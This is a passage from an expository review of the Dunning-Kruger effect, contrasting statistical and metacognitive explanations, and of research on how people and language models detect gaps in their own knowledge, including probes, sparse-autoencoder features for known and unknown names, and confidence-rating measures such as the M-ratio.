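$$\text{estimate} = 60 + 0.3 \times (\text{true percentile} - 50)$$

The 60 is a general belief in being somewhat better than average. The 0.3 is the amount of insight, since a person who stands ten points higher gives an estimate only three points higher. Both numbers are the same for everybody, but the familiar pattern appears:

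| Quartile | True percentile | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 49 | +36 |
| Second | 37.5 | 56 | +19 |
| Third | 62.5 | 64 | +1 |
| Top | 87.5 | 71 | −16 |

Kruger and Dunning objected that regression alone should affect the top and bottom quartiles equally, whereas in their studies the bottom quartile's error was nearly four times as large. They were right that regression alone is symmetrical. If the 60 in the formula were 50, the errors would be +26 for the bottom quartile and −26 for the top. But the rule also accounts for the difference they found, because raising the 60 to 66, the average self-rating of ability in both the humour and logic studies, gives errors of +42 and −10, a ratio of about four to one.

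Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, were early proponents of this explanation. (Krueger is not the Kruger of the original paper.) In their replication, the errors of high and low scorers became symmetrical when they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average belief. They also tested several possible differences in metacognitive skill, and none explained the errors.

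Unlike the double-burden account, the explanation predicts that people will rate themselves below average on a task they find hard, and that the best performers will then misjudge themselves the most. With 40 in place of 60, the formula gives errors of +16 at the bottom and −36 at the top. McIntosh and Della Sala describe a 2006 experiment in which Burson and colleagues produced this reversal by making quiz questions harder, demanding very precise answers. The worst performers then judged themselves fairly accurately while the best greatly underestimated themselves, which a lack of insight among the unskilled cannot explain.

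The limits of the scale can also contribute. Someone at the 2nd percentile can guess far too high but only slightly too low. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argue that this is enough to explain the whole pattern. Their data come from 665 students in Moscow, who predicted their marks out of 100 halfway through a statistics exam and earned a bonus point if they came within three marks. In their basic model, a prediction is the true mark plus random error, with predictions below 0 raised to 0 and those above 100 lowered to 100. If the error has a standard deviation of 12.5 marks, a student who will score 5 predicts about 8 on average, even though the error itself averages zero.

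However, the limits matter only near the ends of the scale. They make almost no difference for a student who will score 40, which is close to the average in this exam. To fit the data nearly perfectly, Magnus and Peresetsky also had to assume random errors with a standard deviation of about 30 marks, although the students' predictions missed by a standard deviation of about 13. The limits also can't explain why Kruger and Dunning's weakest logic students thought they had 14.2 right answers out of 20 instead of 9.6, since neither number is near the end of the scale. Limits probably add to the effect on percentile scales, where the bottom quartile is close to zero by definition, but they are not the main cause.

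The difference between these explanations matters to anyone relying on self-assessments. Overestimation disappears on a new test if it comes only from sorting people by a lucky or unlucky score, but if it comes from the rule above, people at the 12th percentile really do think they are near the 49th and will think so next time. Dunning is therefore right that the misjudgements are real, whatever produces them. McIntosh and Della Sala agree that the pattern is strong and dispute only that it is evidence for the double-burden account.

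### Looking for extra error among the least skilled

If everyone estimates their own ability by the same rule, a plot of self-estimates against true ability should follow a straight line, with the same amount of scatter along its whole length. If unskilled people have less insight, the line should flatten or the scatter should widen at the low end. Quartile averages are too coarse to show either pattern.

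Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for both signs in 2020, using intelligence tests and self-ratings from 929 people. Self-ratings rose in a straight line with test scores, and the size of people's errors around that line was almost unrelated to their scores, with a correlation of −0.05. They concluded that the effect was mostly a statistical artefact.

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how the two researchers had converted self-ratings into IQs. Participants had marked one of 25 boxes, from low intelligence to high, and the researchers had spread these evenly over IQs from 40 to 160. Box 20 therefore became an IQ of 135, which only about one person in a hundred exceeds. Hiller thinks someone who marks box 20 more likely means the top fifth or so, which corresponds to an IQ of about 112. In his view, the conversion exaggerated the errors of intelligent people and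 hid those of less intelligent people.

The objection was reasonable, but it did not change the result. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) reports a reanalysis using Hiller's own conversion, which again found no evidence of extra error among the less intelligent. Dunkel and colleagues also published an attempted replication in 2023, with a self-rating built from two short questions. Hiller has similar doubts about their conversion, and he reports that Dunkel told him it would be most valid not to transform the data at all. The dispute is a good reason to ask people for percentiles or test scores, which need no conversion.

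Asking people how sure they are of their self-estimates may test awareness more directly. In *Unskilled and unaware*, Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked 653 students in the United Arab Emirates to estimate their mark in a quiz and rate their confidence in that estimate from 1 to 5. The bottom quartile averaged 47 marks but estimated 71. They were less confident in their estimates than the top quartile (3.2 compared with 3.9), so they had some sense of their uncertainty. But within the bottom quartile, students with larger errors in their estimates were more confident in them, while in the top quartile such students were less confident.

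Coutinho and colleagues' data suggest a simpler explanation for this result, which they take as support for Kruger and Dunning. In every quartile, students who gave themselves higher marks were also more confident in their estimates. A higher estimate is usually further from the truth for a weak student and closer to it for a strong one. This tendency alone would therefore make confidence rise with error among weak students and fall with error among strong ones.

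### Two studies of judgements about individual answers

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths provide the best evidence for the double-burden account in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (2021). They repeated Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logic tests online with 3,515 and 3,543 participants, enough to compare people score by score instead of by quartile.

They modelled each participant as a reasonable person estimating their own ability. The person starts with a general belief about how good they are, forms an impression of whether each answer was right, and combines the two by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. An error term, ε, is the chance that the impression of any one answer is mistaken. If *p* is the chance of answering a question correctly, then

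$$P(\text{believes the answer is right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

When ε is 0, the person always knows whether an answer was right. When ε is 0.5, the result is 0.5 for every *p*, so the impressions carry no information and the person relies on the starting belief. Even when ε is 0, low scorers overestimate themselves somewhat and high scorers underestimate themselves, because everyone's estimate moves partway towards the starting belief.

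Jansen and colleagues then compared two versions of the model. One gives everybody the same ε. The other lets it fall as scores rise:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0 - \alpha \times (\text{share of questions right})$$

The second version fitted better in both studies. In the best fit for grammar, ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. For logic, it fell from 0.50 to 0.35. The statistical evidence for the difference was strong, even after a penalty for the extra parameter.

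Letting ε vary improved the model only slightly, reducing the squared error of its predictions by about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. As McIntosh and Della Sala point out in their rejoinder, the two versions looked almost the same when Jansen and colleagues plotted the results by quartile. Most of the classic pattern is therefore present without any difference in insight. Jansen and colleagues chose 4,000 participants per study because their simulations favoured the double-burden version a little over 80% of the time with samples of that size. Gignac and Zajenkowski's sample of 929 could easily miss so slight a bend, which may be why they found nothing.

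The other study is the experiment by McIntosh and colleagues, whose M-ratio finding was described in the previous section. It had only 151 participants, all students or graduates, but it collected far more information from each. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one piece missing, and participants chose between two candidates for the gap. They first attempted 48 puzzles, which measured their skill, and then another 90, rating their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. At the end they estimated their overall score and their rank among other students.

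The Dunning-Kruger effect appeared, although the skill score came from separate puzzles. The lower people's skill, the more they overestimated their rank (a correlation of −0.57) and their score (−0.43). The ratings of individual answers made it possible to look behind this pattern:

| Measure from the confidence ratings | Correlation with d' |
|---|---|
| Meta-d' (information in the ratings) | 0.66 |
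| M-ratio (share of available information used) | −0.13 |
| Metacognitive bias (average confidence, adjusted for accuracy) | 0.30 |

Poor performers were worse than good performers at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but only because they had less information to go on. They used just as large a share of the information they had. They were also less confident than good performers, which contradicts the popular picture of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

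It is harder to say whether the weakest participants' confidence was low enough. They scored barely above chance, yet their average confidence was about 2.3 on the four-point scale. McIntosh and colleagues consider this appropriate because the best performers gave similar ratings when they were wrong. But the scale runs from "very uncertain" to "very certain" and has no point that means 50%, so we can't tell from it whether people who are almost guessing are still too confident in their answers.

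The M-ratio result also has limits. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.29 to 0.05, which makes a large fall in efficiency among the less skilled unlikely but does not rule out a small one. The researchers also excluded six participants from this analysis because their ratios were extreme, and all six had low d', where the M-ratio is least reliable.

McIntosh and colleagues present their results as refuting the double-burden account, and Jansen and colleagues present theirs as supporting it, but the findings hardly conflict. Both groups conclude that low scorers are worse at judging whether their individual answers are right. They differ in what they can say about why low scorers are worse at this.

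Jansen's error term, ε, combines two causes. A person may misjudge an answer because they lack the relevant information or because they monitor themselves badly. The ideal observers from the previous section with a d' of 2 and a d' of 1 both monitor themselves perfectly. If they have to call each of their answers right or wrong, both will call every answer right, because the chance of being right never falls below 50%. The first will be mistaken about 16% of the answers and the second about 31%, nearly twice as many. If low scorers simply knew less, we would therefore expect them to have a larger ε.

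Jansen and colleagues also inferred ε, the rate at which people misjudge their own answers, from a single estimate of the total score rather than from judgements about each answer. They acknowledge that changing how firmly people hold their starting belief produces similar patterns. That may be why their best fit implies that even someone with a perfect score misjudges 35% of their own answers, which seems unlikely if taken literally.

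The combined evidence supports a weak form of the double-burden account, in which people who know less about a subject have less information for spotting their errors, but not the strong form, in which their self-monitoring is also worse. Kruger and Dunning's wording about shared skills suggests the strong form, but their grading and training experiments fit the weak form equally well.

Someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones may miss successes as easily as failures, so having less information need not lead to overestimation either. McIntosh and Della Sala describe an earlier experiment that separated poor insight from overestimation. People pointed at dots on a touchscreen, and the researchers gave larger dots to those with poor aim and smaller dots to those with good aim, so that everyone hit about half. People with poor aim were still worse at judging their individual attempts,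 but they no longer overestimated their success more than the others did. The difference in insight was therefore probably not causing the difference in overestimation.

### Confident errors from wrong rules

Both sides in *The Psychologist* accept that psychological causes can produce real overconfidence when people follow a wrong rule they believe to be right. Dunning gives the example of £100 invested for 20 years at 5% annual compound interest. The correct total is about £265. Some people add £5 a year and confidently answer £200 because they have a clear method, while others have no method and know they are guessing. Dunning reports that the effect is strongest when people hold systematic misconceptions of this kind.

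The card puzzles may be another example. People who fail them often turn over the cards that the rule mentions, A and 7, and see nothing wrong with that choice. If many of the students did this, the training worked by replacing a wrong rule for choosing cards with a right one, which would explain why a short lesson changed their self-assessments so much.

A misconception affects confidence differently from a simple lack of knowledge. An answerer with no evidence either way can report 50% on a two-choice question and be well calibrated, but a wrong rule feels like strong evidence for the wrong answer. If a test mixes questions that trigger the misconception with questions the answerer can only guess at, the wrong answers may receive the highest confidence. The AUROC can then fall below 0.5, which a lack of information would not cause except by chance. In their remark about Slovenian proverbs,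 Kruger and Dunning similarly distinguish having no idea of the answer from having a wrong idea.

### What a valid test requires

The same problems can arise in a test of any person or language model. An evaluator should use one set of questions to find out where the person or model is weak and another to measure confidence there. This applies to individual questions as well as whole subjects, because some of the questions missed on one attempt will be ones the person or model usually gets right, and reasonable confidence on those will look excessive. The evaluator can avoid this by using a fresh attempt or new questions on the same subjects.

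The evaluator also needs a confidence rating for each answer, preferably a probability, to compare with accuracy. A single estimate of the total score may be right by luck, and it cannot show whether the answerer knows which answers were wrong.

Overconfidence in an answerer's weakest subjects doesn't show that it is especially blind to its lack of skill there. Suppose an answerer reports 80% confidence in everything, and is right 90% of the time in one subject, 60% in another and 30% in a third. It will be underconfident by 10 points in its best subject and overconfident by 20 and 50 points in the others. A graph of these results would resemble the Dunning-Kruger effect, but the answerer has no more insight in its best subject than in its worst. To claim that insight declines with knowledge, an evaluator has to show that confidence responds less to differences in accuracy among weak subjects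 than among strong ones. Jansen and colleagues needed thousands of participants to detect such a difference because it was so slight, and even then few participants had extreme scores.

A fair comparison of discrimination also has to account for differences in knowledge. The evaluator can use the M-ratio where it is reliable, or give strong and weak answerers tasks on which they are equally accurate. McIntosh and colleagues did the latter by changing the size of the dots in their task.

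Finally, the evaluator should examine the wrong answers. If an answerer gives a different wrong answer each time, it is probably guessing, and the most we can expect of it is low confidence. If it keeps giving the same wrong answer with high confidence, it may have learned something false. Testing it on questions that are only outside its knowledge won't show how it behaves when it has learned something false.

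## How people and language models recognise that they do not know something

A person or model can lower its confidence on an unfamiliar question only if it has some sign that it doesn't know the answer. Missing knowledge is hard to detect directly, because a fact that someone never learned leaves nothing in memory to find. Yet most people asked to name the mayor of Ulaanbaatar will say "I don't know" at once, without going through any names. They must infer that they don't know from something they can detect, such as how strange the question sounds, and the inference will fail whenever that sign is misleading.

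### Fast "don't know" answers

Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed in 1981 that people decide they don't know something in two steps. They first search memory quickly for anything relevant. If they find nothing, they say "don't know" immediately. If they find something, they take longer, because they have to check whether it answers the question. Counterintuitively, this means people should be slower to say "don't know" when they have been told that the answer is unknown, and the two researchers confirmed this. Someone who has read that nobody knows whether John owns a chair has a relevant sentence to find and check, which takes longer than finding nothing about John's furniture.

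Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, found the same effect with stories, but only in certain conditions. Readers could be faster to say "don't know" when the story never mentioned the matter than when it explicitly left the matter unknown. Their speed also depended on how familiar the question was. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, show that relying on familiarity can mislead people. Those who did not know an answer took longer to say so when the question had been made more familiar, and more of them wrongly claimed to know.

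### The feeling of knowing

People can also sense that they know something they cannot recall at the moment, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. Hart introduced a method to measure it in 1965 (described in Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984). He asked people general-knowledge questions. When they could not recall an answer, they judged whether they would recognise it, and he then tested them with a list of alternatives. According to Koriat (1993), such judgements typically predict recognition better than chance but far from perfectly.

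Hart thought that a monitor with direct access to memory let people detect a stored answer even when they could not retrieve it. If he was right, the feeling of knowing should depend on whether the answer is stored, but later experiments found that it depends largely on other things.

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, argued that people's first feeling of whether they know an answer depends on how familiar the words or numbers in the question are. They gave people repeated practice at arithmetic problems. Before each problem, people had to say very quickly whether they could remember the answer or would have to work it out. Practice with 25 + 39 made people more likely to feel that they knew the answer to 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, although they had never seen those problems. The number of times they had seen the parts of a problem predicted this feeling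 better than whether they knew the answer did.

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, separated the two influences using word pairs in which the first word was the cue for the second. Seeing the cue in an earlier task strengthened people's feeling of knowing but did not improve their recall. When people had produced the second word themselves instead of reading it, they recalled it better, with no change in the feeling.

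Koriat proposed instead that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind when someone tries to remember, whether or not it is correct. He had people memorise nonsense strings of letters, recall as many letters as they could, and judge whether they would recognise the whole string. Their feeling of knowing rose with the number of letters they recalled, including wrong ones. This feeling correlated with later recognition at 0.55, and the number of letters recalled correlated with it at 0.58. People could therefore have predicted their success as well as they did from the letters they recalled, without any special access to the stored string.

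The amount that comes to mind is a useful sign of whether a person knows the answer, because memories are more often right than wrong. However, it can badly mislead people when a question brings up mostly wrong ideas. In a study reported by Koriat and Levy-Sadot, Israeli participants had to name the US state where Yale University is located. Nobody got it right, and 42% named a wrong state. Those who gave no answer thought they had a 45% chance of recognising the right state, but only 8% did. Another group had to name the state of the College of William and Mary. They offered no answers and rightly felt that they did not know. Both questions had the same number of possible answers, but only Yale was familiar enough to make people consider candidates.

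Koriat and Levy-Sadot concluded that both signs matter, one after the other. A familiar name prompts people to search their memory, and whatever they find then strengthens the feeling. To test this, they asked 40 students questions such as who composed or choreographed the ballet *Swan Lake*, or the much less familiar *The Legend of Joseph*. People can think of many composers but few choreographers, so more candidates should come to mind for the questions about music. The researchers chose questions that were about equally hard to answer whether the names were familiar or unfamiliar.

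The students' feeling of knowing, on a scale from 25% (a pure guess among four alternatives) to 100%, averaged 49% for familiar names and 33% for unfamiliar ones. Having more possible candidates clearly raised the feeling only when the name was familiar. This increase is odd, since more candidates ought to make someone less sure of picking the right one.

This account seems better than one based on familiarity alone or on the amount recalled alone. It suggests that people will misjudge their knowledge most when they have heard of a subject but lack the particular fact asked about, and that they should do well with wholly unfamiliar subjects.

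### Claims to know things that do not exist

People sometimes claim to know about things that do not exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew a list of financial terms, including invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks". Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers accounted for their actual knowledge. The link remained when the researchers warned people that some terms were fictitious, so it probably did not come from a wish to impress. In another experiment, people claimed to be more familiar with nonexistent places after the researchers made them feel more expert in geography.

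In such cases, people draw on what Dunning calls "reach-around knowledge", general knowledge that seems relevant and that they mistake for knowledge of the thing itself. Anyone who has read about investing knows what stocks and ratings are, and can form an idea of what a pre-rated stock might be. A modest claim to know the term may even be a reasonable guess about its meaning. But the effect of feeling expert is harder to excuse, because feeling expert doesn't give anyone more information about an invented place. This effect suggests that people also infer what they know about a particular question from what they believe about themselves.

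### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested something like a feeling of knowing in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained language models to read a question and estimate, before answering, the probability that they would get it right. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". To make the training labels, they sampled many answers to each question and counted how many were correct. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) similarly samples twenty answers per question to estimate how reliably the model can answer it, then checks whether a confidence signal adds anything to that estimate.

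The trained models predicted their success well on the kind of question they had trained on. This ability carried over only partly to other kinds of task, where their probability estimates were poorly calibrated. The models' estimates rose appropriately when the prompt included a document relevant to the question or a hint for a mathematical problem.

These results showed that a model contains information about whether it is likely to answer correctly. But the researchers had trained the models to report this information, so the experiment could not show whether it affects how a model without that training replies.

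### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a mechanism that does affect replies. They asked models from Google's small Gemma 2 family about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the cases in between. They then examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise.

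Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of them worked for all four kinds of name. One known-name feature responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". An unknown-name feature responded to the invented player Wilson Brown, the invented song "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". These features separated known from unknown names best in the middle layers of the network, well before the model began its answer.

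The researchers then changed the features while the model was running. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as one about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model so it could not represent this feature, it declined far fewer questions. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown instead of declining. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

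The changes that strengthened a feature were about twice as large as the model's normal activations, so they show that the feature can cause a refusal, but not how often it does in ordinary use. Removing the feature gives better evidence that the model normally relies on it. When a model retrieves a fact about a name, parts of the network called attention heads carry information from the name to the place where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-name feature reduced how strongly these heads attended to the name, which could affect recall.

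The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant. Since the same features controlled refusals in the chat version, chat training probably used a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names that the base model had already learned.

### A default refusal and how it fails

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question. A name like Michael Jordan activates known-name features, which suppress the refusal and let the model answer. An invented name, Michael Batkin, does not activate them, so the model says that it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the known-name features artificially, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

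The same error can occur without any interference. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model apparently could not recall a paper he had written. The Israeli participants made a similar mistake about Yale. A mechanism that checks whether a name is familiar does not prevent this error, because the name is familiar even though the fact is missing.

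Not every model declines by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, attempted an answer unless something in the question prompted a refusal. All of its 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mentioned a year. It never declined a question about an obscure older fact, although it got about two thirds of these wrong. For example, when asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong man. Kazei searched 32,768 features for one that marked made-up answers in general and found none. He suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after its initial training on text.

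Kazei also found a direction in the model's activations that separated refusals from wrong answers, and shifted the activations along it just before the model started to reply. A strong shift towards refusal made all thirty previously wrong replies open with a phrase typical of refusals, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% of them ended up as refusals because the model usually went on to give an answer. Making the model begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals about as often. A shift in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct.

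In this model, then, the direction controls how a reply begins more than whether the model has the fact. Gemma was easier to influence. A very strong push turned 87% of its wrong answers into refusals, and a gentler one turned 30% to 40%. The ability to switch a model's refusals on and off is therefore weak evidence that the model has assessed its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues provide stronger evidence because their features also distinguish names the model knows from names it doesn't.

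### Predicting success from the question alone

Known-name features apply only to names, but a probe can be trained on any kind of question. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues tested whether one probe could predict, across many subjects, whether a model would answer correctly. They gave trivia questions to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the model began to answer. They then subtracted the average activations for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right. The result is a direction that points towards correct answers, and the probe scores a new question by how far its activations lie in that direction.

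For comparison, an outside predictor learned from past results on the same trivia questions which kinds of question the model tended to get wrong. It had no access to the model's activations and instead used a numerical summary of each question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models, with both methods trained only on trivia.

| Questions | Probe on the model's activations | Outside predictor |
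|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the outside predictor did better for five of the six models. On people, cities and simple arithmetic, the probe did better for every model, so it had learned something that carried over to new subjects. On Olympic medals, the probe had a large advantage only for the 70-billion-parameter model, and it did worse than the outside predictor for the Qwen model. Neither method was much better than chance on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems.

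Some models occasionally said "I don't know", although the prompt urged them to answer. The probe's scores for the questions they declined were even lower on average than for those they got wrong, which suggests that the probe and the decision to decline draw on related information. The probe also made an error like the one in Claude. One of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for the birth year of A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh* and was born in 1882.

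Researchers have extended the method to other tasks. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 using the length of the prompt alone. Prediction is harder when a model reasons at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that can reason in this way. At its highest reasoning setting, the usual kind of probe reached only 0.64, while a more flexible classifier reached 0.76, so some of the information was still present in a form that the simpler probe missed. Prediction is probably also harder because success depends on reasoning that the model has not yet done when the probe is applied.

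### Self-knowledge or a difficult question

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting anything specific to that model. Questions about obscure villages are hard for every model, so a probe could do well just by detecting that a village is obscure, as could a person who knows nothing about the model.

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mental states that is unavailable to other people. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a test for models based on the same idea: a model should be able to report on its own state more accurately than another model can from the same outside information. The paper examined whether models could report their temperature, the setting that controls how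 random their output is. Models can sometimes do this correctly, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that their answers follow the style of the text they have just written, which anyone could read, rather than the setting itself.

Tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour have given conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's responses to an altered prompt. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its later behaviour than an explanation of the same answer by a model from another family, even a stronger one. A model's explanations may therefore contain information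 about itself that it cannot use when trained to predict its behaviour directly. But neither experiment tested whether a model can tell that its answer is wrong.

Researchers who use internal probes to predict a model's errors should first check whether a few visible properties of the question predict them just as well. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions from a set of premises. Four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new data better than any probe used before the model answered.

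Results on factual questions are more mixed. Kazei compared probes with the best of several predictors that used only the question's text. On PopQA, a public set of factual questions, the probe's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 points higher for Qwen3-4B, but 25 points higher for Llama 3.2 3B. Size does not explain the difference, since Llama has fewer parameters than Qwen3-4B. Kazei notes that Llama's developers trained it to decline questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Such training may make a model's gaps in knowledge easier to detect from its activations. However, outperforming a text-only predictor does not prove privileged access, because another language model reading the question might also recognise which facts are obscure.

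Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained some probes to predict a model's errors from its own activations, and others to predict the same errors from a different model's activations on the same questions. The main comparison used versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Gemma's own activations predicted its errors slightly better on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors. They may therefore contain more information about which questions are hard.

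The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so if Llama's activations predict that Llama will succeed, they usually predict that Qwen will too. This overlap could hide any privileged knowledge, so Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at questions that only one of the two models got right. On these, each model's own activations predicted its errors better than the other models' activations did for factual questions, but not for mathematics. The advantage on facts appeared in the middle layers and grew in the later ones, which would fit a signal that comes from trying to recall a fact. The same broad pattern appeared in the larger Qwen-3-32B, though not on all three sets of factual questions.

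The advantage was small, mostly between 0.015 and 0.035 in AUROC when averaged over layers. The published differences also imply that a model's own activations reached an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.61 (0.5 is chance) on these questions, even at the best layer.

Looking only at disagreements also puts the outside model at a disadvantage. A sign that Llama will succeed is normally a good reason to expect Qwen to succeed, but it is misleading whenever only one of them gets the question right. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions alone cannot explain the advantage of a model's own probes, because the outside probes got worse by more. But the outside model's disadvantage would produce the same pattern. The result is still evidence for some privileged knowledge about facts, because an outside model's activations can only mislead in this way if they contain something specific to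 that model.

Most of what the probes detect seems to come from the names and nouns in a question. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to these words, gave them to the model in a plain sentence, and trained new probes on the resulting activations. On the three sets of factual questions, the new probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance, although the sentences left out what the question asked. Reder and Ritter similarly found that people's feeling of knowing depended more on the parts of a problem than on whether they knew its answer.

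Familiarity gives good warning of missing knowledge when a name hardly ever appeared in a model's training data, and a different model could often give the same warning. It is much less useful for finding a gap in the model's knowledge of a familiar subject, such as the birth year of a famous author. Recognising such a gap requires information about whether the model can recall that particular fact. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that models have a little of this information. Chi and colleagues (2025), whose work they cite, describe a harder case, in which a model recalls something false about a subject and its activations look the same as when it recalls something true.

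## Measured metacognition in language models

A language model's activations contain some information about whether it can answer a question. Users and overseers benefit only if that information affects the model's stated confidence or its decision to answer. Research on this is recent, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it sparse and fragmented, with little consensus on how to define or assess metacognition in a model. Some studies analyse confidence ratings, as psychologists do with people, while others instead examine whether a model acts on its uncertainty.

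### Confidence ratings on two-choice tasks

The M-ratio requires a choice between two options, so Servajean and Servajean gave three models from 2025 three such tasks. The models read one sentence at a time, chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the first task, they judged whether the sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion, and in the second, whether it came from speech or writing. In the third, they judged whether a "the" was missing, after the researchers had deleted one from about half the sentences. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the opinion task and 10,000 in each of the others.

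| Task | Model | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Opinion | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Opinion | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
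| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The models' confidence ratings reflected 65% to 90% of the available information. People typically score about 80% in psychology experiments, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

AUROC alone would have been misleading, because it also depends on how well the model does the task. DeepSeek's M-ratio was about the same in the opinion and missing-word tasks, but its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.57 because the model was much worse at the missing-word task, so its ratings had less information to draw on. The two measures can even give opposite rankings. DeepSeek's ratings in the opinion task had a higher AUROC than Mistral's in the speech-or-writing task (0.80 and 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69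 and 0.77). *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) similarly warns that an easy task can make a model's metacognition look good by accident.

AUROC also falls when a model uses few points on the scale, because answers with the same rating count as ties. Outside the opinion task, Mistral used little more than two of the five ratings. An ideal observer with a d' of 0.86, Mistral's meta-d' for missing words, could reach an AUROC of about 0.64 with a fine scale. If that observer gave nine answers in ten the same rating, its AUROC would drop to about 0.55, Mistral's score.

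GPT-5's and DeepSeek's M-ratios did not change significantly between tasks, so their self-monitoring seems not to have worsened as their ability varied. Mistral's M-ratio fell from 0.90 on its best task to 0.69 on its worst. This might reflect a real decline in self-monitoring or, as in Guggenmos's simulation, only the effect of constant noise at a lower d'.

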